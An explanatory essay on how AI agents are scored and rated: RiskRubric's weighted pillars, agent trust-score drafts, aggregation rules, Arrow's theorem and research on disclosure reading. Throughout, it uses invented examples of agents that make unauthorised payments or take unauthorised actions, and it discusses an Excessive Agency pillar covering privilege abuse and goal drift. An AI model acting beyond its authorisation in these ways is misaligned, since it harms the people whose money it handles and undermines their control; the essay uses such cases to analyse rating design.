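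The scores come largely from simulated attacks. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) combines how often attacks succeed with how likely they are and how much harm they could do. The results feed into six "pillars", including a new one, Excessive Agency, which concerns whether a system stays within its limits. PointGuard AI, a security company that helped develop the framework, says this pillar covers risks including abuse of privileges, authorisation failures and drift from the intended goal.

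Suppose an invented bill agent scores 90 on five pillars but only 20 on Excessive Agency, because it often makes payments that nobody authorised. The published 2026 weights give it a score of 78.8:

| Pillar | 2025 weight | 2026 weight | Agent's result | Contribution to the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 | 18.0 |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 90 | 14.4 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 90 | 14.4 |
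| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 90 | 14.4 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 90 | 14.4 |
| Excessive Agency | – | 16% | 20 | 3.2 |
| Reputation | 5% | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | | **78.8** |

The agent would still score 75.6 if its result on Excessive Agency were zero. The Alliance plans to adjust the weights for different types of service, so a real agent's score could differ. But in any weighted average, good results can offset bad ones.

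Other aggregation rules would weigh the same results differently. A geometric mean multiplies the results instead of adding them, so a very low one counts for more. A rater could also use the lowest result as the rating, or set a minimum score. The next table compares the invented agent with one that scores 78 on every pillar.

| Aggregation rule | 90 on five pillars, 20 on Excessive Agency | 78 on every pillar |
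|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| Lowest result | 20.0 | 78.0 |
| Floor of 50 on every pillar, then weighted average | Fail | 78.0 |

The agent that makes unauthorised payments ranks first only under the weighted average. Readers therefore need to know the aggregation rule as well as the list of measures to understand a rating.

The Cloud Security Alliance encourages buyers to look at the pillars as well as the overall grade. In its guidance on the first version, it suggested that security teams check a model against minimum thresholds for reliability and privacy, and add monitoring where the model's transparency is poor. A team that also set a minimum threshold for Excessive Agency would catch the invented agent, but it would have to look beyond the overall grade and choose that threshold itself.

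#### Several scanners and a confidence index

In the first version, a single testing system, or "scanner", produced all the scores. The new version starts with three operators: Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. They must keep their raw test records for audit, disclose when they score their own or an affiliate's products, and get reasonably stable results when they repeat a test. However, Tumeryk is not independent of the scheme. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for the new version and that the company offers assessments based on it.

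A new confidence index will depend on how many different scanners contributed to a score. This keeps the amount of evidence separate from the agent's result, much as an assurance level does in the Agent Reliability Profile. But if the index only counts scanners, it doesn't measure whether they agree. Three scanners that gave an agent 69, 70 and 71 would produce the same confidence as three that gave it 40, 80 and 90.

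Scanners can disagree widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, a signal the researchers judged unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The two collections of servers were different, and Schipper has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. RiskRubric's shared method may make its scanners agree more, and publishing the spread between their scores would let readers check whether they do.

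The Alliance released the method and the concept paper in June 2026 and planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter. In mid-November its website still described the launch as upcoming, although Tumeryk had introduced a beta version of its assessment in June. It is also unclear whether agents will be included from the start. Catteddu, the Alliance's chief technology officer, lists both agents and MCP servers, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) mentions only MCP servers in addition to models.

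### Agent trust scores and registries

AILuminate and RiskRubric rate systems based on test results. Other schemes try to build a reputation for each agent from its past behaviour, roughly as credit bureaus do for borrowers.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) explicitly compares agent raters to credit bureaus. Its proposal, AGTP-TRUST, standardises how to identify an agent, record evidence about it and exchange a score between 0 and 1, but lets each rater choose its own formula. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and a new agent should start between 0.4 and 0.6. Two raters can give the same agent different scores, and each shop or agent decides which raters to accept.

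The proposal keeps identity separate from behaviour, so an agent can have the highest tier of identity verification and a trust score of only 0.30. Hood recommends that raters publish their methods and break each score down into its parts, but doesn't require either. In the draft's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance, and has an overall score of 0.78. The simple average would be 0.825. The rater may use another formula, but nobody else can reproduce the overall score without knowing that formula.

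Hood also advises against simple averages, because a low result on a critical measure such as provenance should dominate the total. If a rater treated Excessive Agency as critical, the agent's score of 20 on that measure would therefore count heavily against it.

AGTP-TRUST is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. It has no formal standing, and this version expires on 30 December 2026. Hood describes it as an early draft with placeholders for the calculation method and the list of measures.

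ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to RNWY. It sets up public registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and checks on their work. Anyone can post a numerical rating of an agent, with an optional review. The standard prescribes no formula for combining ratings, so it supplies evidence for a trust score but doesn't calculate one. Because anyone can post, fake feedback is a concern. RNWY gives the example of 99 reviews from accounts all created on the same day.

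HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* is a draft method for turning such evidence into a score. It takes a weighted average of whatever signals apply to an agent. Its published default weights include 1 for feedback from ERC-8004, 1 for the share of time the agent is available, and 6 for results from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

Suppose these were the only three signals for a bill agent, with 99 for availability, 90 for the Arena and just 20 for feedback, because customers complained about wrong payments. Its trust score would be:

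(1 × 99 + 1 × 20 + 6 × 90) / 8 = 82.4

Because the weights are public, anyone can see when a chatbot's popularity has offset low customer satisfaction in its score, but most people who see a score of 82 won't check. Publishing the formula also doesn't improve the choice of measures. The method counts a model's size towards its trust score, for example, and transparency only makes that choice easier to criticise.

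### The case for ratings

Supporters of ratings can accept that many existing formulas are poor. Their argument depends on three claims about what a good rating could do:

1. Experts judge evidence about agents better than most relying parties can.
2. It is cheaper to judge an agent once than for thousands of people to judge it separately.
3. A common scale makes agents easy to compare, so developers compete to be more trustworthy.

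If all three hold, most people would make better decisions with an expert's verdict than with the underlying facts, and agents would also improve.

**Expertise** matters because test results are easy to misread. A statistician would question the money-laundering agent's clean result on invented facts, which most customers would take at face value. An expert is also more likely to notice that an important test is missing. These are strong reasons to want an expert's help with the evidence, but weaker reasons to let the expert decide how much each kind of failure matters. The large disagreements between MCP scanners also suggest that expertise in this field is not yet very reliable.

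A summary rating saves firms time, but a structured disclosure would provide part of the same saving. Suppose 1,000 firms are considering the same bill agent, and each would need 40 hours to test it and 5 hours to interpret the results. If one tester does the work and publishes the results, the firms save almost 40,000 hours in total, whether the results appear as a structured disclosure or a grade. A grade would also save most of the 5,000 hours the firms would otherwise spend interpreting the results.

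Cloud Security Alliance (2025) promotes RiskRubric as a way to avoid "time-consuming and costly tests", which is mainly an argument for sharing test results, whether or not they are summarized in a rating. A rating also saves readers the work of interpreting the results, which matters most to people who couldn't interpret them at all. Without a rating, a consumer choosing a bill-paying app on a phone may use no evidence. Both disclosures and ratings save less testing if firms set up the agent differently from the version tested, and someone still has to pay the tester.

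A common scale should strengthen competition, because a developer with a C has a reason to want a B. Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold for Excellent beyond what chatbots had achieved at the time, to encourage progress. But developers compete on the rating, and raising it may not improve safety.

If a B starts at 80, the invented agent with 78.8 needs another 1.2 points. Its developer could get them by raising Security from 90 to 96 or Excessive Agency from 20 to 27.5. A developer who finds the security work cheaper will do that, and the agent will get its B while making as many unauthorised payments as before. Requiring a score of at least 50 on Excessive Agency for a B would prevent this, because improving security alone would no longer be enough.

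## When one score can serve readers with different risks

A rater who requires a score of at least 50 on Excessive Agency has to judge that 50 is good enough, which may be true for one customer and not for another who needs a much higher score. As the money-laundering example showed, the same failure harms some people more than others. If one agent finishes more tasks and another stays more reliably within its permissions, two readers with the same evidence can have good reasons to rank them in opposite orders, and a single ranking will mislead one of those readers.

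### Two agents and two firms

A reader's expected loss from one task is the probability of each kind of failure times what that failure would cost the reader, added up over all kinds:

Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

The probabilities (p) depend on the agent, and the losses (L) depend on the reader. Suppose agent A fails 2% of its tasks and takes an unauthorised action in 0.5% of all tasks, while agent B's rates are 8% and 0.05%. For a firm that wants an agent to order office supplies, a failed task costs $10 in staff time and an unauthorised order costs $50 to send back. For a firm that wants an agent to pay suppliers, a failed task also costs $10, but an unauthorised payment costs $10,000.

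| Firm | Expected loss per task, agent A | Expected loss per task, agent B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders supplies | $0.20 + $0.25 = $0.45 | $0.80 + $0.025 = about $0.83 | A |
| Pays suppliers | $0.20 + $50 = $50.20 | $0.80 + $5 = $5.80 | B |

If a failed task costs F and an unauthorised action costs U, A is the better choice when

0.02F + 0.005U < 0.08F + 0.0005U

which simplifies to U < 13.3F. The ranking therefore depends only on how many times worse an unauthorised action is than a failed task. The ratio is 5 for the first firm and 1,000 for the second. Every reader with a ratio below 13.3 should choose A, however large or small the sums, and one score could serve all of them. In fact, any score that adds up failure rates with fixed weights is the expected loss of one imagined reader, whose losses have the same ratio as the weights.

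Choosing A by mistake costs the firm that pays suppliers an extra $44.40 per task, while choosing B by mistake costs the other firm an extra 38 cents. A rater who can publish only one ranking and wants to minimize total losses should put B first, unless firms of the other kind run more than about 118 tasks for each task run by firms that pay suppliers.

Readers can also change their own losses. If the firm that pays suppliers capped its loss from an unauthorised payment at $100, its expected loss would be $0.70 with A and $0.85 with B. A would then be the better choice, but a rater who didn't know about the cap couldn't know that.

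Expected loss is only a rough guide. It treats a one-in-2,000 chance of losing $10,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $5, which is wrong for a firm that would go out of business if it lost $10,000. Small probabilities are also hard to measure, as with the invented facts in the money-laundering test. With a test of 1,000 tasks, it would be hard to distinguish B from an agent that takes unauthorised actions a fifth as often, although the difference is worth $4 per task to the firm that pays suppliers.

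### How often agents have different strengths

The ranking reversed only because A and B were each better at something. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Princeton's reliability tracker, provides some evidence on how common this is. The researchers tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail.

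The results go into twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One measure of consistency shows why a success rate alone isn't enough. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1, while one that solves every task in four attempts out of five has a consistency of 0.36. Both succeed 80% of the time, but a firm can learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop assigning them to it.

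Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety improved noticeably over the two years, but consistency improved little. Larger models were generally safer and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. A buyer who switches to a larger model may therefore get fewer violations but less repeatable work. The study used only two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, and relied on a language model to judge violations, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

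In the same results, however, the most capable models from each developer broke the fewest rules, so the newest agent may sometimes be better on every measure that matters. In that case, all readers should prefer it, and any sensible score will rank it first. For example, an agent C that failed 1% of tasks and took unauthorised actions in 0.04% would be a better choice than A or B for every reader.

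How often one agent beats another on every measure depends on the number of measures. If two agents had even chances on each of four unrelated measures, one of them would win all four only one time in eight. With twelve measures, the chance would be about one in 2,000. Real measures tend to improve together to some extent, so the real chance is higher. But even from a correct ranking, a buyer can't tell how much the better agent is worth. Compared with the better of A and B, agent C would save about 33 cents per task for the firm that orders supplies and $1.70 per task for the firm that pays suppliers. If C cost an extra $1 per task, only the second firm should buy it.

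A single score also works when the readers' losses are alike. Two hundred dental practices that use an agent to confirm appointments probably have much the same losses, and a rater could design a score for them. But that score could mislead other readers whose losses differ. Ferrario describes a hypothetical vendor that offers two airports a choice of two equally accurate face-recognition systems. One is faster, which gives it a higher "system operational adequacy" index and a much higher licence fee. The extra speed is worth nothing to the airports because passengers are queuing anyway. Officials could work this out if they saw accuracy and speed separately, but the index alone would make the more expensive system look better.

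### Averages, minimums and floors

A rater who publishes one score for everyone has to choose a rule for combining separate scores. Suppose the rater scores task failures from 100 (none) down to 0 (10% or more), and unauthorised actions from 100 (none) down to 0 (1% or more). Agent A then gets 80 for task failures and 50 for unauthorised actions, while agent B gets 20 and 95.

| Aggregation rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ranks first |
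|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 65 | 57.5 | A |
| Average with 99% of the weight on unauthorised actions | 50.3 | 94.3 | B |
| Minimum | 50 | 20 | A |
| Floor of 90 on unauthorised actions, then average with equal weights | Fail | 57.5 | B |

With equal weights and these scales, a weighted average counts one unauthorised action as much as ten failed tasks. The rater would have to put about 99% of the weight on unauthorised actions to match the losses of the firm that pays suppliers. The scales matter as much as the weights. If the rater gave a score of 0 at an unauthorised-action rate of 0.6% instead of 1%, the equally weighted averages would become 48 for A and 56 for B, reversing the ranking. Readers therefore learn little from published weights such as RiskRubric's unless they also know the scales.

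**The minimum** favours the agent with ten times as many unauthorised actions here, even though it sounds like the cautious choice. It gives B a score of 20, its result for failed tasks, and ignores everything else. It would also give A the same score as an agent with 50 on both measures, although every reader should prefer A.

**A floor** of 90 allows unauthorised actions in at most 0.1% of tasks. Whatever the weights, it would protect the firm that pays suppliers, but it would cost the other firm 38 cents per task if that firm chose B as a result. A floor strict enough for every reader could also exclude every agent. Floors work best for results that almost nobody would accept, or when the rater sets different floors for different uses. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that requirements should rise with autonomy, since an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant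 to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it works on its own.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but catastrophic failures, but their safety score is itself a kind of average:

Safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with serious violations in 1%. On this scale a serious violation is only four times as bad as a minor one, but an unauthorised action costs the second firm 200 times as much as it costs the first. Even a separate safety score can therefore hide differences that matter to some readers.

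### The Profile's headline level

The minimum makes more sense for the Agent Reliability Profile's headline level, which Hsu and colleagues set at the lowest of the assurance levels for the autonomy tier, operating domain, actions and controls:

Headline level = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an independent assessor has verified the bill agent's domain, actions and controls at Level 3, but the firm has only stated that the bookkeeper reviews each payment. The headline is the lowest of the four levels, so it is Level 1. An average would be 2.5, which would suggest fairly strong evidence for the whole claim even though nobody had tested the bookkeeper's review. Using the minimum also avoids the problem of scales, because all four parts use the same three levels in the same order. It loses information, since a Profile with Level 1 throughout would have the same headline, so the draft also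 shows the level of each part.

The headline level summarises the quality of the evidence, not the safety of the agent. A buyer who mistook it for a safety grade could easily choose an agent with a Level 3 Profile that pays suppliers without approval over a less risky one with a Level 1 Profile that only reads invoices.

### Ranking agents by counting wins

A rater might try to avoid scales and weights by ranking the agents on each measure and counting wins. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this approach to an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. They apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one coherent ranking and also meet three conditions:

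- If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show what goes wrong with three older models on a test of formal logic.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
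| Shortness of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Whichever model ranks first, another beats it on two of the measures. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the test's 57 subjects, although they searched for combinations of measures that would produce one.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks Arrow's third condition, that the order of two models should not depend on a third. On a history test, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model but faster than Claude, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude down to fifth. Claude fell because it now ranked one place lower on speed. The same kind of reversal occurred in 44 subjects.

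Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not prevent a firm from comparing agents by expected loss. Agent A's expected loss for the first firm is $0.45 per task, whichever other agents are for sale. But the calculation needs each firm's own losses, which differ. Counting wins ignores the size of each difference and still does not produce a ranking that suits everyone.

Gordienko and colleagues stress that majority comparisons can still give a coherent ranking. They do so if, for example, the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. However, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks in a benchmark disagree, the more its overall ranking changes for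 trivial reasons, whether the benchmark combines scores or rankings. Overall rankings are therefore least stable where agents' strengths differ most, which is also where readers most need the separate results.

### When a coarse grade can tell people more

If developers don't have to publish their separate results, those with middling results may prefer not to. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a vaguer grade can then leave the public better informed.

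Suppose agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own agent's quality, and a certifier can measure it perfectly. Applying for certification costs a developer as much as it would gain if buyers raised their estimate of its agent by 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers whose agents score above 80 apply. Buyers assume that an uncertified agent's quality is 40, the average of those below 80, so a developer whose agent scores exactly 80 would gain 40 points by applying and break even. A developer whose agent scores 60 would gain only 20 points, so it doesn't apply.

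Now suppose the certifier only announces whether an agent has passed a mark of 50. Buyers value a certified agent at 75 and an uncertified one at 25. The gain of 50 is more than the cost, so every developer above 50 applies, including the one at 60. Buyers know less about the best agents but more about those in the middle, and the average squared error of their estimates falls from about 427 to 208. A mixed scheme that gives a simple pass from 40 to 80 and exact scores above that reduces the error further, to about 107.

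In this example, pass-or-fail grades lose their advantage over exact scores if applying costs less than about 31 points. Requiring everyone to take part would also remove the need for coarse grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels gave exact or finely divided grades, whereas all five mandatory ones did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. This fits the theory, but five mandatory labels are very few, and simple labels may also be popular because they are easy to read. *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, by Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, explains coarse credit ratings differently. In its model, agencies make ratings coarse to earn more, although society may still benefit.

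For AI agents, the result suggests that if disclosure is voluntary, and a Profile shows every error and costs a lot to produce, perhaps only developers with excellent results will publish one. Cheap Level 1 Profiles or a legal duty to disclose would reduce this problem. But the model treats quality as a single number on which all buyers agree, so the result gives no reason to think that one grade would suit both the firm that orders supplies and the firm that pays suppliers.

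### Why raters of companies disagree

The examples so far assume that raters know the facts and only have to combine them. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct show that this assumption is optimistic. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. For credit ratings, it is about 0.99. A company in one rater's top tenth could be below average for another. Investors pay for ESG ratings, so the disagreement can't be the result of companies paying for favourable ones.

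To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. They then divided the disagreement between each pair of raters into three parts:

- **Measurement** accounted for 56%. For example, one rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases.
- **Scope** accounted for 38%. One rater might include lobbying while another left it out.
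- **Weights** accounted for only 6%.

A second method of calculation made scope as important as measurement, but weights remained a minor cause.

Disclosure could fix part of the measurement problem. Raters disagreed even on simple facts, such as whether a company's chair and chief executive were different people, where the correlation was only 0.59. A standard field with a shared definition should resolve that disagreement, but it would do less to correct for raters' judgement. Companies that did well in one of a rater's categories tended to do well in its others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who likes a company marks it generously throughout. Another is that some raters won't give a good mark to any company that leaves a question blank, whatever its conduct. A structured disclosure would at least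 let readers see which questions the company didn't answer.

Standard fields would also only partly reduce differences in scope. Every rater would have the same facts about an agent, but one could still ignore privacy while another included it. Disclosure would not make raters agree on weights, and it doesn't need to, because readers with the facts can apply their own. Berg and colleagues favour standardising what companies disclose and sorting raters' data into common categories, while letting raters choose their methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves because they think it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

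The 6% for weights measures how much the raters' choice of weights affected their disagreement, not how much readers' losses differ. It therefore does not refute the argument from different losses, even though that argument is about weights. Weights also matter less when results rise and fall together, as they often did here. For example, a tenth of S&P Global's categories were enough to explain three-quarters of its overall rating. Agents A and B have opposite strengths, so which one ranks first depends on the weights. Even so, raters of agents would probably reduce their disagreements more by first agreeing on what counts as an unauthorised action than by debating how much weight to give it.

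## Whether people read and use detailed disclosures

Readers who want to weigh the facts about an agent for themselves have to read them, understand them and act on them, and people drop out at each step. If a third of customers read that the bill agent pays without approval, a third of those understand the risk, and a third of those act on it, the disclosure changes the behaviour of one customer in 27.

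Another part of the overload argument is that most people are right not to start reading, because reading costs more than its expected benefit. That benefit is the chance that reading will change the decision, multiplied by what the better decision saves. If a consumer's time is worth £12 an hour and the bill agent's disclosure takes 15 minutes to read, reading it costs £3. A 1% chance that it would lead to a better choice worth £100 is worth only £1. A company that sends millions of pounds through the same agent might pay an analyst £400 for a day's reading, but a 1% chance of avoiding a £100,000 loss is worth £1,000. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the chances exactly before reading, but they suggest that the same document can be worth reading for one relying party and not for another.

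### What reading costs

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, or ten minutes' reading. From traffic data for 2008, they estimated that an average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading every policy would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Skimming would still take 154 hours a year, based on a test in which 212 people looked things up in a policy and typically needed about six minutes just to find the company's address.

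The estimate extrapolates the yearly number of sites from weekly and monthly figures, and people don't need to read the privacy policy of every site they visit, such as a weather site. But it shows that ten minutes per document can sound reasonable to the company that writes it and still be too much for a person who receives hundreds. AI agents would add more documents to read, and their disclosures expire. Someone with ten agents, each with a ten-minute disclosure renewed every month, would spend 20 hours a year reading them.

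### How many people open the documents

Surveys exaggerate how much people read, because few like to admit that they don't. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) instead used records of every web page that 45,091 US households viewed on the sites of 66 software companies in January 2007. All the sites let shoppers read the licence agreement before buying but didn't make them open it.

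To separate shoppers from people who had come for a manual or a software patch, the researchers tried three definitions of a shopping visit: viewing at least two pages, viewing at least five, and starting to check out. The result hardly depended on the definition. On sites that sold software, between 0.05% and 0.17% of shoppers opened the licence. Under the loosest definition, they opened it in 55 of 120,545 visits, and the median time on it was 29 seconds. An average licence had about 2,300 words, which takes eight to ten minutes to read. A later version of the study, with 90 companies, also found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence.

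Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of reading against the benefit, even if they almost always decide not to read.

Licence agreements are a hard test for disclosure because they are in legal language, buyers can't negotiate them, and most of the terms matter only in a dispute that will probably never happen. A bill agent's error rate describes something the agent does every week, so consumers might well take more interest in it. But even if shoppers were about 100 times more likely to look at it than at a licence agreement, only one or two in ten would do so.

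Investors have more money at stake and often some training. US public companies file their annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in EDGAR, a free online database. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, examined the database's logs from 2003 to 2012. In the two days from filing, investors requested the average company's report 28.4 times. The median company's report received only nine requests on the day of filing, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018).

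The logs don't capture every reader, because investors can also get the information from Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance or the company's own website, as Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, found that the average user opened very few filings in a quarter, while a small group used the database almost daily. One request from a pension fund can move more money than a thousand from private investors, so nine requests are not necessarily too few. But with so few requests, detailed financial disclosure must work mostly through a small number of specialists, if it works at all.

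### What readers make of an empty field

Readers of a disclosure still have to interpret it, and missing entries are especially easy to misread. In theory, missing entries need not do any harm, because sellers who can prove their quality for free should do so until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose developers' test results run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), each equally common. If buyers assumed that silent developers were average, at 3, those with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The average among silent developers would then be 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish, leaving only those with a 1 silent. If this happened in practice, voluntary disclosure would be enough, because buyers would learn as much from silence as from a bad result.

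Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game much like this one. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher guess. As the theory predicts, players reported good numbers and withheld bad ones. But many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The players who said nothing generally expected this, so withholding a bad number was a sensible strategy.

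Repeated feedback reduced the guessers' mistake. An insurer gets a lot of feedback because it can compare hundreds of application forms with later claims, but a consumer who installs one bill agent gets almost none and may never find out what result a blank entry concealed.

The guessers also knew that the other player had seen the number. Buyers of AI agents lack that advantage, because a developer who publishes no safety test may never have run one. Suppose that half the developers in the earlier example have no result. Even perfectly rational buyers would then value a silent developer at about 2.6, because the untested agents average 3 and the only tested developers who stay silent are those with a 1 or a 2. Unravelling would stop there, and the developers with the worst results would look almost average.

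This is one reason to be careful with the empty safety fields in the AI Agent Index. Assuming that every blank hides a bad result would be unfair to some developers, but ignoring the blanks would reward others for hiding bad results. A form could help by replacing the single entry for "absent" with two, "not tested" and "tested, result withheld", and making developers choose one. If developers answered truthfully, buyers could then be much more suspicious of a withheld result.

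### Two attempts to change a decision

People can also read and roughly understand a fact without changing what they do. The SEC tried a shorter document, a summary prospectus for mutual fund investors. John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian tested it in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2009). Participants chose a portfolio of share funds and one of bond funds, some using the full prospectuses and others the summaries. The researchers found no evidence that the summaries changed participants' choices.

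The participants also made an expensive mistake, whichever document they were given. Some of the funds charged a sales load, a fee for buying in. A good fund might earn the fee back over a long period, but over a single month the only way to do well was to keep loads as low as possible. Participants with a one-month investment didn't do this. If they understood the fees, their choices made sense only if they expected an annual return 24 percentage points higher than the cheapest portfolio's. They more probably overlooked the loads or didn't understand them.

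Another experiment had more success with people borrowing real money. Payday lenders make small loans due on the borrower's next payday, usually for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. The law already required lenders to state the annual percentage rate (APR), which was usually over 400%, but quite a few borrowers in a survey gave the APR as 15%, apparently confusing it with the two-week fee.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested other ways of presenting the cost on the envelopes that a national chain of payday lenders used to hand over cash. Each of 77 stores used different envelopes on different days, in random order. One version showed the total fees on a $300 loan, $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, and compared them with the cost of the same debt on a credit card, $2.50 and $15. Another compared the loan's APR with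 the rates on car loans, credit cards and mortgages. A third showed how many times people typically renewed a loan before paying it off. A control group got the usual envelope. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* reports the results for the 1,441 participating borrowers over about four months.

| What the envelope showed | Reduction in borrowing per pay cycle | Compared with the usual envelope |
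|---|---|---|
| Fees added up in dollars | $55 | −23% |
| APR next to other rates | $38 | −16% |
| How often people renew | $28 | −12% |

Borrowers who saw the fees in dollars were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in later pay cycles, an 11% reduction, which implies that the share borrowing fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of those who would have borrowed again still did, perhaps because they needed the money and had nowhere else to get it. But printing a few extra lines costs very little, and few disclosures have done as well in practice.

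The envelope and the summary prospectus were both short, so length alone doesn't explain why only the envelope worked. The prospectus gave the load as one fact among several, and investors had to work out what it meant for a one-month investment and then compare it across funds. On the envelope, the calculation and comparison were already done, and it reached people who faced the same choice again every payday. Borrowers had already received the APR on their loan forms, so the envelope seems to have made it useful by putting it next to the rates on more familiar loans.

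This explanation is plausible but far from proven. The two experiments involved different people and different decisions, and each envelope combined several psychological ideas, so Bertrand and Morse can't tell which one mattered. Another limit, raised in Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), is that the lender's own behaviour stayed the same during the trial. A lender losing business because of an envelope would presumably redesign it. Developers of AI agents could likewise redesign a warning, because they control the screens on which consumers would see it.

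The envelope gave borrowers a fact and left them to judge payday loans for themselves, so it was closer to a very small disclosure than to a rating. The bill agent's developer could do something similar on the screen where a customer switches on payments. The test found three wrong payments in 1,000, so the developer could tell a household with 20 bills a month to expect a payment of up to £500 to go to the wrong account about every 17 months.

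Someone has to choose that fact, though, and whoever does makes part of the judgement a rater would make. A concrete figure can also seem more certain than it is. With only three errors in the test, the true interval between errors could plausibly be anywhere from six months to seven years.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring disclosure have failed almost everywhere and that better design won't fix them. They say people dislike making unfamiliar decisions and often lack the background to understand the information. A single document can contain too much to absorb, and people can receive too many documents to pay attention to each one, even when they are short. Simplifying each document helps with the first problem but does little about the second. Lawmakers keep adding requirements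 because disclosure looks cheap and hardly anyone opposes it.

Ben-Shahar had earlier made a similar case about contracts. According to Bakos and colleagues, he thought that rules giving people more opportunity to read the small print were useless and possibly dangerous. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) identifies one danger. In its four studies of consumers whom a seller had deceived, clauses they hadn't read still put them at a disadvantage once they discovered the deception. An agent's disclosure might do the same. If page nine states that the agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier, a customer who loses money this way may feel there is no point in complaining.

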